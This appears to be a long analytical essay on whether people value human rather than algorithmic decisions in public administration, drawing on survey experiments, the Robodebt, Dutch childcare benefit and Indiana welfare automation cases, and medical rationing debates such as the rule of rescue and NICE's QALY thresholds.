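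Participants on average preferred humans to algorithms with the same record. But many of those who preferred humans believed that humans perform better in the real world. About as many participants believed the reverse and tended to prefer algorithms, though slightly less strongly. People apparently don't set aside their existing beliefs when a survey gives them a figure, so telling them that two decision-makers are equally accurate doesn't rule out accuracy as an explanation for their preferences.

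These results favour the accuracy explanation, but they don't prove it. Some people may like the idea of a human judge and then persuade themselves that human judges are better. Something other than performance could also explain the slight imbalance between the groups. But if many people preferred human decisions regardless of performance, we would expect more people to choose a human even when they thought algorithms did better.

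In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found another small preference for humans at equal performance. British participants rated whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servants, the average was 45.4, a little below the neutral point of 50. Telling some participants that claimants could ask for redress did not change their preferences, so the lack of an appeal probably does not explain the preference for humans. But participants may have doubted that the program was as accurate as the survey stated.

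### Identical messages with different labels

Accuracy matters much less when people want sympathy, because there is no single correct way to comfort someone. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described something emotional that had happened to them and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written it and others that AI had.

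People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed care or shared feeling. People who suspected that their human correspondent had used AI found the reply less empathic.

This is the best experimental evidence here that people value what an act expresses, because the words were the same and no decision depended on them. The pattern also makes sense, since a program can identify what someone is upset about, but "I feel for you" has little value unless whoever says it feels it. Participants might have had a general prejudice against AI, but that would not easily explain why care and shared feeling mattered most.

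Both the wording of a message and its source affect whether people feel heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI.

An office could therefore make claimants feel more heard by sending them AI-written letters under an official's name. If claimants value the attention itself, they would get only a convincing imitation of it, but if they value only the feeling of being heard, they would lose nothing until they found out. Ratings can't show which they value, because people who believed an official wrote the letter would rate it highly either way.

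We also can't apply these results directly to Marta, because the participants wanted comfort from a stranger and she wanted a housing benefit. A warm message from a human could even irritate someone who has just lost her rent money.

### How much people would give up

Researchers often use conjoint experiments to measure how much people care about several features at once. Participants repeatedly choose between options with randomly varied features, and researchers calculate how much each feature changes the chance that participants choose an option.

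*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used this method with 2,143 people in Britain. For work visas, participants were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which officials made three quarters of the decision than one in which the algorithm made all of it. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent made them 18 points more likely to choose a system. On these figures, the human involvement had about the same effect as four or five points of accuracy. Removing the right of appeal made participants 9 points less likely to choose a system, about twice the effect of the human involvement.

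In one version of the parking permit experiment, permits depended on location and officials had little discretion. People again preferred the most human involvement on offer. In another version, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion. Here people preferred officials to make only a quarter of the decision, and they liked three quarters no more than none. This is more surprising, because we might expect people to want someone who listens when the decision depends on their needs. Perhaps they worried that an official with so much discretion would have favourites.

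The preference for human involvement in visa decisions was stronger among people who would rather deal with an office in person or by phone than through an app. Human involvement made little difference to keen users of apps.

König and colleagues, in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, surveyed more than 3,000 Germans about algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. The experiment tested how much people would give up for transparency and for involving those affected in the design. Participants chose between two algorithms or no algorithm, so it didn't test whether they preferred human decision-makers.

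The burglary algorithms predicted between 5 and 15 of every 100 burglaries, and respondents valued transparency in them as much as about four more correct predictions. For algorithms that detected between 85 and 95 per cent of cases, transparency was worth just over six more correct predictions. König and colleagues conclude that people will trade transparency for small gains in effectiveness.

These gains may not be small. Predicting nine burglaries instead of five is an 80% increase, and detecting 91 cancers in 100 instead of 85 means missing nine instead of fifteen. Someone who would really give up gains like these for transparency cares a great deal about transparency.

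Participants probably did not think about it this way. They valued a step up in effectiveness about equally whether the algorithm caught 5 or 85 per cent of cases. They may have been responding more to the steps on the scale than to the number of burglaries or cancers. If so, how much effectiveness they seemed willing to give up for transparency depends partly on the range of figures the researchers chose to show.

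The participants also did not seem to care what kind of transparency they got. They valued letting the agency that used the algorithm see how it worked about as much as having independent experts test it. They also valued asking for people's opinions during the design about as much as requiring their consent. Perhaps they saw consultation as a sign of respect, even without a veto. They may also have been choosing quickly, since the researchers kept answers from anyone who spent an average of at least five seconds per choice.

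Dong and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in welfare decisions. American participants would accept a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy to get a decision one week sooner, and British participants about 5 points. The two figures are hard to compare because the usual wait was eight weeks in the American survey and four in the British one, so a week was a larger share of the British wait.

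In all of these surveys, people were willing to trade safeguards against performance. But a typical participant was choosing how the state should treat a visa applicant or a claimant they would never meet, and was not giving up anything of their own. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that an office can close its counter if the replacement is accurate enough.

### Answering about an imaginary case

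Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers were much the same, probably because imagining a personal stake is a poor substitute for having one. Participants were paid $1.50 for about eight minutes on the vignettes, and none was waiting for a real decision about a school place. The similar answers could also mean that a personal stake doesn't matter.

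Chugunova and Luhan's participants did have a stake, but they earned less than nine euros on average, and losing part of that is not much like losing a home. People under real pressure might care more about getting an answer quickly than about courtesy, or they might value courtesy more because a refusal that changes someone's life seems to call for an explanation from a person.

Preferences can also change as people get used to automation. Miller and Keiser collected their answers in December 2019, as did Horvath and colleagues, when most people had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation. Dislike of automated decisions should fade if it came only from unfamiliarity. It could last much longer if participants disliked the decisions because nobody had considered the applicant, although people may also stop expecting consideration that they never receive.

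Researchers could test this by repeating the German signature experiment in Denmark, where software already makes most decisions in some areas of government. A gap of the same size there would make unfamiliarity a less likely explanation.

The hardest problem is finding out whether a preference concerns meaning. A participant who rates a human decision 5 and an automated one 4 could be thinking about respect, mistakes, discrimination, the chance of persuading someone or a bad experience with a chatbot. A better experiment would vary how much attention the file received separately from who made the decision. Some people would read about an official who studied the file, others about an official who approved a program's recommendation without reading the file, and others about a program that took everything in the file into account. All of them would learn that the application was correctly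 refused and that nothing in the file could have changed the outcome. If people still preferred the official who read the file, and said this was because she had treated the applicant as someone who mattered, an expressive explanation would be much more convincing.

### Claimants and everyone else

Respectful acts, such as an official listening to a taxpayer, are directed at a particular person. National surveys mostly ask bystanders, so their averages can hide the views of the people directly affected.

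Dong and colleagues looked for such differences in three studies with 3,249 people. The first used an American sample in which about a fifth of participants claimed welfare benefits. The second had nearly equal numbers of British people who did and did not claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In both studies, claimants were less willing to let AI decide, by an average of just under 6 points on the 100-point scale.

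That difference is modest, since answers varied widely within both groups, but it shows how an average can mislead. In the American sample, the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and about 4.7 points above the claimants', so an office that followed it would mainly be following the wishes of people who don't use its services.

Non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted. The researchers asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, and British non-claimants by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid the British participants for accurate answers. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing current claimants, did not noticeably improve accuracy. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

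Claimants may have preferred public servants because they feared a wrongful refusal, not because they wanted to keep their interviews. In every version the Americans saw, the program wrongly refused more people than public servants did, and claimants have more reason than non-claimants to fear this. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The two groups differed more on speed, to which claimants gave only about half as much weight. But all the options in that study were AI programs, so it doesn't explain why claimants preferred public servants in the other two.

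The result also complicates the case for using programs to spare people contact with officials. Claimants were on average warier of a program than other people were, even though many recipients of American cash aid have described such contact as humiliating. Claimants may have expected to be treated with just as much suspicion and to have a harder time arguing. Some presumably would have preferred a program, but an average for claimants doesn't show this, just as a national average doesn't show how claimants differ from other people.

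A combined figure can also hide differences by race. If Miller and Keiser had reported only a combined figure, the 16-point difference among black respondents would have shrunk to about 5 points, because white respondents outnumbered them by more than two to one and hardly reacted to the photographs. A reader could easily have concluded that the officers' race made little difference to anyone.

An office that wants to know whether it can replace Owen's interview with a letter should therefore ask people who have had to claim, both those who got an interview and those who got only a letter. It should ask separate questions about being heard, being refused and having to wait.

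## Welfare: automated contact, hearings and apologies

Two Australian inquiries heard from benefit claimants who had dealt with Robodebt, an automated debt system. The witnesses were not a representative sample, since people the system had hurt had the most reason to come forward. But they were describing their own experiences rather than rating a hypothetical letter.

Courts and official inquiries have also examined a Dutch campaign against childcare benefit fraud and an Indiana system that replaced caseworkers with call centres. Wrong decisions caused most of the harm in all three cases. To see whether anything expressive was also lost, we can suppose that every decision had been correct and ask what people could still complain about.

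### Robodebt and the missing phone number

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the scheme began. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes an older practice in which officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. If someone's declared income didn't match the tax records, an official read the file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the official asked the employer for details.

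In 2015 the government decided to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years. It expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through these checks. The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The system sent people an income figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't, it spread their pay evenly over the period their employer had reported and calculated a debt from the average.

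Suppose a student claims benefits and earns nothing for half the year, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as if she worked while claiming. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt. By January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion.

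The staff who set up Robodebt deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The hundred-hour office only stopped holding meetings, but Robodebt's staff also made it hard for people to start a conversation themselves. This failed even as a way to save money. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its savings target.

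A Senate inquiry recorded claimants' views of this treatment in *Accountability and justice* (Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, 2022). The law blog barnoldlaw reposted the relevant chapter in *Robodebt* (2022). One person, "dejected, beaten, stomped on and feeling dehumanised", paid the full amount just to end the matter and concluded that the agency didn't care about the people it served. A woman with a brain injury kept getting calls demanding repayment while her debt was under review, although her file recorded that recovery was on hold. Staff told her adviser that a computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it.

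Those calls would have been wrong however polite the caller, because the agency was supposed to have stopped collecting. Another witness objected that staff had wrongly said on the phone that the witness's circumstances had changed. Speaking to a human being didn't help that witness, because the official only repeated the mistake.

The commission thought the process was unreasonable even for people who really did owe money, because they suddenly faced demands to repay benefits they might have spent years earlier, and nobody could tell them clearly how much they owed or why. The sudden demand is a material hardship. The missing explanation is partly a practical problem, since people can't check a figure without knowing where it came from. But someone who owed exactly A$2,000 could still feel that a government demanding it should give her a reason. A clear letter would probably have been enough,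 as the German experiment with signed and unsigned notices suggests.

The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts. The department could lawfully charge it only with evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, but it seems to have treated the debt itself as proof. So even someone who really owed money could be accused without evidence, and a refund would not withdraw the accusation. The commission concluded that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", a complaint that would stand even if the amounts had been correct.

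The government's attitude is harder to judge. By Blackburn's test, leaving out a phone number does not by itself show contempt, because saving money is a credible reason for it. But by January 2017 the press had published many stories about false debts, and the country's main body for welfare organisations had written to the minister. Ministers attacked the critics and continued the scheme. Since they could no longer claim not to know about the problem, disregard for claimants becomes a more plausible explanation. However, they mainly disregarded whether people owed the money, and we can infer little from that about what a conversation would have been worth to claimants.

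### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials made many of the harmful decisions themselves. The tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their entitlement later. For years it made some parents repay a whole year's allowance over small errors, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. A parliamentary committee described the consequences in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020). After a fraud scandal in 2013, the government expanded its anti-fraud work and expected it to pay for itself, which gave the authority a reason to recover as much as it could.

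Parents lost the chance to explain themselves before the authority acted. When it suspected a childminding agency of fraud, it could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients without first investigating each family. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined its treatment of 232 such families. Parents who sent in documents could be told that their evidence was incomplete without being told what was missing. Officials also classed some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from the usual repayment plans. When parents later asked for their files, some received pages almost completely blacked out.

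An algorithm played a smaller part. It gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using nationality in this process was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials weren't told why the algorithm had selected a case, so they had to check it without knowing what problem to look for.

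Correct and proportionate decisions would have spared these families from financial ruin. But suppose the algorithm had selected only families who really owed money, and had still treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Every demand would have been accurate, but the state would still have treated foreignness as a reason for suspicion, as in Anderson and Pildes's example of dividing drivers by race in a petrol shortage. Part of the complaint is material, since Dutch citizens with similar debts would have been more likely to avoid repaying them. But using nationality this way would be insulting even if both groups repaid the same share of what they owed. This is the clearest expressive harm in the three cases, and more meetings would not have removed it.

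The lack of a hearing is a separate ground for complaint. Even a parent who had committed fraud could say the authority should have listened to her before treating her as a fraudster. The suspended pupils in *Carey v. Piphus* had a similar complaint.

### Indiana's call centres and the loss of a caseworker

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with IBM to modernise applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance) and cash aid. Previously, claimants usually had a caseworker at a county office. Under the new system, they applied online or by phone and sent their documents to a central processing site, where any available worker handled the next task. The state wanted to cut costs, delays and fraud. According to the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in *Automating Inequality* (2018), officials also wanted to stop assigning claimants to individual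 caseworkers, because they saw close relationships between the two as an opportunity for fraud.

Documents went missing, and people who missed an appointment or a form could lose their benefits for "failure to cooperate". Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital. She had told the call centre, but the state cut her off. She died in March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

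Indiana cancelled the contract that year and moved to a hybrid system with more face-to-face contact at local offices. In 2016 its Supreme Court ruled that IBM had materially breached the contract.

A competent system would have recorded Young's call and kept her insured. If the rules had allowed no exception for illness, ending her insurance would have correctly applied a cruel rule, and the notice would still have described a dying woman as uncooperative. The state could have avoided that insult by changing a few words. A caseworker who already knows that a claimant is ill is harder to replace. Even if every decision had been right, claimants would have had to explain themselves to a different stranger each time they called. Some might not have minded, particularly if they had disliked their caseworker.

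In a 2023 study, the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer measured the practical effects of welfare automation going wrong in Indiana. The state had introduced the system in only some counties, so they could compare those counties with the rest. A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent for food stamps, 24 per cent for cash aid and 4 per cent for Medicaid. Among people already receiving benefits, the needier ones were more likely to drop out.

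### What happens when an office closes

In Indiana, the loss of caseworkers coincided with new software, new document rules and many mistakes. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li studied a simpler change, the closing of American Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs later.

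After a closing, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16 per cent, while applications fell by 10 per cent. Suppose 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded. After the closing, 90 apply and 42 succeed. The area has lost ten applications and eight awards, so the lost applications were not mainly hopeless ones. Either the people who gave up had unusually strong cases, or those who still applied did worse with less help. The effects were largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions.

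Crowding at the neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than longer journeys. So closing an office also affected people who had never used it, because more applicants now came to their own offices.

Closing an office therefore doesn't hold outcomes constant, because many of these applicants would have received money if their local office had stayed open. Managers who cared only about getting benefits to eligible people would already have had a reason to keep the office open. Some applicants probably also valued being treated kindly by the staff, but a fall in awards doesn't measure how much.

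### Caseworkers who override a formula

Officials may also use what they learn from people to correct a formula. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on two years of fieldwork at an agency in Wisconsin, where they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency had to use CANS, a 104-item assessment of a foster child's needs and strengths. CANS was originally meant to help people discuss a child's care, but the state had also turned the answers into a formula that determined which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home the child needed and how much to pay the foster parents.

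CANS scores covered only the previous 30 days. One child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. Staff expected the crisis and raised the child's scores in advance. They also exaggerated other children's needs when a higher payment might persuade foster parents to keep a child. Payments fell as a child's behaviour improved, which penalised foster parents for doing their job well.

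Nearly all of these complaints concern bad predictions and bad incentives. The complaint about pay comes closest to being about expressive value, because one supervisor wanted a way to reward foster parents who worked hard to give children a normal life. A pay cut after months of devoted care might well feel like ingratitude, but foster parents could also object to it simply because they lose income. Saxena and Guha interviewed staff, not children or parents, so their study can't show whether families valued a caseworker's attention for its own sake.

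The agency had also built its own tool, 7ei, which created meetings instead of replacing them. Experienced colleagues met with caseworkers to discuss and score seven aspects of a case, such as the child's relationships and the support available to the caregivers. One supervisor said she got the most out of the conversations. But these conversations were among staff and were meant to improve decisions. They also depended on a large investment in training and supervision.

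Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, ask when an official should override a recommendation if she can do so only a limited number of times. Suppose she has one override left and two weeks to use it. Next week there is a 50 per cent chance that an override would help someone, and the average gain if it does is 10. Saving the override is therefore worth 5, so she should use it this week only if the gain is at least 5. Measuring every gain in units a hundred times smaller would multiply the numbers by a hundred but would not change her choice.

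When she should use her override depends on how the gains are distributed, not just on their average. If every useful override brings a gain of about 10, she should use hers on the first suitable case. But if nine in ten bring a gain of 2 and one in ten brings 82, the average is still 10, and she should usually wait. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of overrides and periods, under certain assumptions about the distribution of gains.

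They then looked at homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to their placements and counted any that differed from the tree's prediction as overrides. The odds of sending a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were about 5 per cent lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, perhaps because difficult cases had waited over the weekend.

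The data suggest that caseworkers have more room for judgment when places are available. If listening works the same way, a crowded office may stop listening to people long before it installs a program. The data don't show that the overrides reflected better judgment, because the researchers didn't observe how much each one helped. The findings also aren't evidence of expressive value, because the model counts only gains in welfare and the data don't include the caseworkers' reasons. A caseworker who gave a mother a better place as a sign of respect would look the same in the data as one who thought it would help her keep a home.

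### Apologies and compensation

Making amends for a scandal like Robodebt involves both paying money and expressing regret. In 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved the proposal that became the scheme. As prime minister he apologised for it in June 2020, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. Bill Shorten became minister for government services after Morrison's party lost power. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, he said that 22 of the 2,114 words in a later speech by Morrison expressed regret and that Morrison had used the rest to exonerate himself.

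Shorten was a political opponent, and word count is a poor measure of sincerity, since a good apology can be one sentence long. His complaint that Morrison used the other 2,092 words to deny responsibility is stronger. If he is right, the denial undermined the regret Morrison had expressed.

In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a motion apologising to the victims and to front-line benefits staff. As The Canberra Times reported, the opposition voted against the motion because it referred to former ministers' involvement. If Gilbert is right about groups, the House could still apologise as a body, because its members accept that a majority vote decides what it says. But a victim could reasonably find an apology less convincing when many of the people who owe it voted against it.

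In 2017, a debt collector took A$11,500 from the bank account of one victim, a Ms de Somerville, while she was on a repayment plan. She said in The New Daily (2023) that she didn't want "an empty apology" from people trying to save their reputations. She wanted an apology backed by reform, which she thought would signal that the government would not let this happen again. Reform would also protect people from false debts, so we can't tell how much she valued the signal alone.

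In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported. That is an average of A$3,800 each. The government then planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, compensation for the state's treatment of people on benefits could have caused some victims to lose benefits.

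The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare affair in January 2021. This changed little in practice, because an election was due in March, the ministers stayed on as caretakers and Mark Rutte remained prime minister afterwards. The resignation was mostly symbolic, and parents could disagree about whether it symbolised responsibility or an attempt to avoid blame. The government also promised victims at least €30,000 and gave them personal case handlers. One route to further compensation begins with a conversation in which parents tell their story. This helps to establish what they lost and gives them the hearing the authority had denied them.

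### Restoring contact

The Australian commission recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, more social workers, and a choice between online, phone and in-person contact. It also told the benefits agency to treat debtors with dignity and to avoid language that makes people ashamed of needing help. The government accepted all of the recommendations, some only in principle. According to its progress update, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a recommendation about people's vulnerabilities has been implemented, and staff can now see those vulnerabilities on people's records. This can spare people from repeating a painful story, though it doesn't show that anyone listened to them.

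Australia is now putting people back into another automated process, which can stop payments to job seekers who miss appointments or other required activities. A 2022 law gave officials more discretion over cancellations, but nobody updated the largely automated system to match, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported. The employment department (DEWR) promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider matters such as family violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said penalties awaiting these new safeguards would probably resume in early 2027. His *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* describes human involvement and the use of discretion "where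 required by law".

The department has promised that a person will make the decision, but not that the job seeker will meet that person. An official can consider the risk of homelessness by reading a file, and a good decision could keep someone housed. But the job seeker may never learn whether anyone read the file carefully. If the official only approves what the system recommends, the new step will be a formality.

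Some advocates for claimants don't think more officials are the answer. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre told The Point (2026) that extra staff would "make zero difference" to the hundreds of thousands of people whose payments outsourced employment services put on hold each year. He complained of threats, bullying and abuse from these services, and for people treated like that, appointments with a human being are part of the problem.

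Australian employers now report wages to the government, usually every payday. Many witnesses at the Senate inquiry supported more automation here, using these reports to prevent overpayments, though some were cautious. One shift worker never knew in advance how much work there would be. The agency told this worker to guess, then demanded a large repayment when the guesses were wrong. Other people avoided asking former employers for old payslips because they would have had to reveal that they had been on benefits. If the agency already has the right figures, nobody has to guess their earnings or ask a former employer for payslips. Robodebt also used employers' figures, but it left claimants to find the evidence when those figures were misleading.

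## Medical triage: rescue, lotteries and scoring rules

Health services have limited money, donor organs and intensive care beds, so doctors and officials have to decide which patients to refuse. Patients can die as a result even when the service follows its rules perfectly. People often find these refusals intolerable, even if the calculations behind them are correct. They may be objecting to the deaths, or to what a refusal expresses about the person who dies.

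### The rule of rescue

In 1986 the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death, even when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. We search for people lost in the snow without first working out the cost per survivor, and Jonsen thought transplant teams and artificial hearts appealed to the same impulse. He considered the duty morally important but worried that it was becoming "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational" (quoted in Charlton 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*).

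Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half that quality. Suppose a drug costs £300,000 and would give a dying patient, Grace, three more healthy years. That is £100,000 per QALY. If a blood pressure programme produces a QALY for £10,000, the same money would buy 30 healthy years, perhaps five each for six people who would otherwise have had a stroke. Nobody will know who those six are, because nobody can tell which patients would have had a stroke without the programme.

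Choosing Grace means 27 fewer healthy years overall. If the only reason to choose her is what the rescue symbolizes, that symbolism has to be worth more than the years other people lose. Owen's hearing was much easier to justify, because it took only twenty minutes of an official's time.

Real gaps in cost-effectiveness can be wider. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, cites an estimate that the money needed to gain 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis could gain 1,197 through campaigns to stop smoking. Yet Britain gives dialysis to everyone who needs it. Sinclair also imagines a minister refusing to rescue the Chilean miners trapped in 2010 because the cost per life-year was 20 per cent above the normal limit for medical treatment, a decision that would have infuriated the public.

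### Oregon's first list

Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid to more poor residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness so that the state could pay for those above a cutoff. On the first list, surgery for appendicitis came just below splints for a jaw disorder, and surgery for ectopic pregnancy came just below caps for exposed teeth. Both surgeries almost always save patients who would otherwise probably die.

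Some invented figures show how this can happen. If an appendix operation costs $5,000 and gives 40 healthy years, each year costs $125. If a tooth cap costs $50 and gives a benefit equal to 0.4 healthy years, each year also costs $125. The two treatments tie because, under the formula, capping a hundred teeth is worth as much as saving one life.

The commission blamed faulty data, but the physician David Hadorn disagreed in a 1991 analysis that Sinclair quotes at length. He thought the estimates were reasonable and the method had failed, because "people cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened". The commission abandoned the first list and sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top.

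Hadorn's explanation doesn't quite fit, since a list of treatments contains no identified people. Readers may have pictured someone with appendicitis, but they could also have objected on behalf of a stranger they would never meet. Many people think a large benefit to one person matters more than tiny benefits to a hundred, even if the totals are equal, and that is a view about outcomes. So Oregon's formula left out something people cared about, but it was probably the special importance of preventing a death rather than the meaning of trying to prevent one.

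### NICE and the patients it meets

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments are worth their cost. It asked its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, whether to follow the rule of rescue. According to the summary of NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of the 27 members wanted the rule followed in certain exceptional cases. One consideration they listed was whether people would feel that society's worth was diminished if it seemed to act inhumanely.

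NICE overruled them two years later. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported that the British Medical Association objected, and that the chairman of its ethics committee asked what it mattered if doctors wasted "a few pounds" while doing their best for humanity. But that money would otherwise have treated other patients. NICE's *Our principles* still rejects the rule, and counts the needs of patients "who are not known and not represented".

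Charlton argues that NICE nevertheless acts much as the rule would require when it assesses drugs for very rare diseases. NICE now accepts a cost of up to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for most drugs, but up to £100,000 to £300,000 for these. Research suggests that the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000, so Charlton calculates that each QALY from these drugs probably displaces 6 to 60 elsewhere. By 2021 NICE had assessed 13 such drugs and recommended all of them, including one that it expected to treat a single patient a year.

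NICE says it sets the higher limit because medicines for so few people are hard to develop and test. Charlton objects that this doesn't explain why such medicines deserve so much priority. She claims only that NICE's decisions match the rule, not that NICE makes them for the sake of rescue. If Anderson and Pildes are right that a state's attitude lies in the reasons it accepts, we can't tell from the approvals alone whether NICE is expressing special regard for these patients.

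Patients and carers also give evidence to NICE's committees. When a disease affects only a few dozen people, the committee may meet a large share of those who would benefit, and Charlton thinks this makes their needs more vivid. The people who will lose treatment never appear, because nobody knows who they are. The hearings may therefore shift money toward the people who are heard. Owen's interview did not carry this risk, because it couldn't change the decision.

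### Regard for whom?

In *The rule of rescue*, the health economists McKie and Richardson (2003) defend rescue on the grounds that it makes people better off by strengthening their belief that they live in a community that places great value on life. In an earlier paper also called *The Rule of Rescue*, Richardson and McKie (2000) point out that the usual ways of measuring QALYs miss this benefit. In one of these, the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of being cured. This measures how bad an illness is for the person who has it, but not how much everyone else gains from knowing that someone tried to help.

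They suggest measuring the rest separately by asking people how many patients with a lesser problem they would help instead of saving one life. Rescue would then have its own score, just as an office could score hearings separately.

However, a stronger belief in one's community is a consequence of rescue, so a rescue that nobody heard about would lack this benefit, and a convincing film of a rescue might provide nearly all of it. To defend rescue on properly expressive grounds, one would have to claim that abandoning a trapped miner to save money shows disregard for him even if nobody ever finds out.

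McKie and Richardson themselves raise the main objection to both versions, that being identifiable is not a fair reason for getting more help. The six people who would have avoided a stroke belong to the community as much as Grace does. If rescue is meant to express that every member matters, it is strange to let more members die because they can't be identified yet. Richardson and McKie think the unfairness is worse when media coverage created the demand for a rescue.

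In Sinclair's sharper example, a panel approves an expensive drug for a patient it has met. A week later, under new general criteria, a clinically identical patient is refused the drug, and officials explain that they never met him. Few people would accept that explanation. Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, are more willing to allow exceptions in clinical decisions about identified people, but Sinclair's second patient would complain about exceptions of this kind.

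Sinclair thinks that rescue intuitions reflect something other than identity. One candidate is a concern for people who would die young. But we would also dig for elderly miners, so he adds that people need some warning of death to settle their affairs and say goodbye. For someone with almost no notice, an extra month may be worth far more than usual. Both considerations are about what happens to the patient, so a better measure of outcomes could include them. If he is right, a scoring system could preserve much of the rule of rescue without a separate term for symbolism.

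### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt asked how societies ration things people need to live. A society first decides how much to provide, then who gets it. It can leave the second decision to a market, an official body, a lottery or custom. Each method damages some value people hold, so societies tend to switch between them as the damage becomes obvious.

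In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get the few available dialysis machines, and considered their supposed worth to the community. Reports of this caused an outcry, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. This avoided openly ranking kidney patients, but people still died of other conditions for which Congress had made no such promise.

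Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that appearances of this kind have real value. They wrote that where institutions depend on the idea that life is beyond price, "a refusal to save lives is horribly costly", in a passage quoted in Keating (2005), *Pricelessness and Life*. Calabresi thought that societies do trade lives for other things. He noted that the builders of the Mont Blanc tunnel could expect about one worker to die per kilometre. But he thought accident law could put a price on safety without the moral harm of doing so "obviously and directly", a phrase from a later book quoted in a Cato Institute review.

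This argument applies to optimizing systems, though it was written about courts and committees. The designers of a scoring rule have to make its trade-offs explicit, at least to themselves. If part of a method's value lies in leaving those trade-offs unstated, even an accurate score destroys that part. But when they are left unstated, citizens can't examine how their government decides who lives. Patients' groups can argue with NICE's price per QALY because NICE publishes it.

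Keating doubts that the only options are to put a market price on life or to take comfort in not discussing the tradeoff. Some American safety laws require firms to reduce serious risks as far as is feasible, even when the expense exceeds the savings. He argues that lawmakers who adopt such a rule respect the special importance of life while admitting that safety has limits. A designer could build a similar requirement into a program, like the minimum of ten meeting hours in the hundred-hour office.

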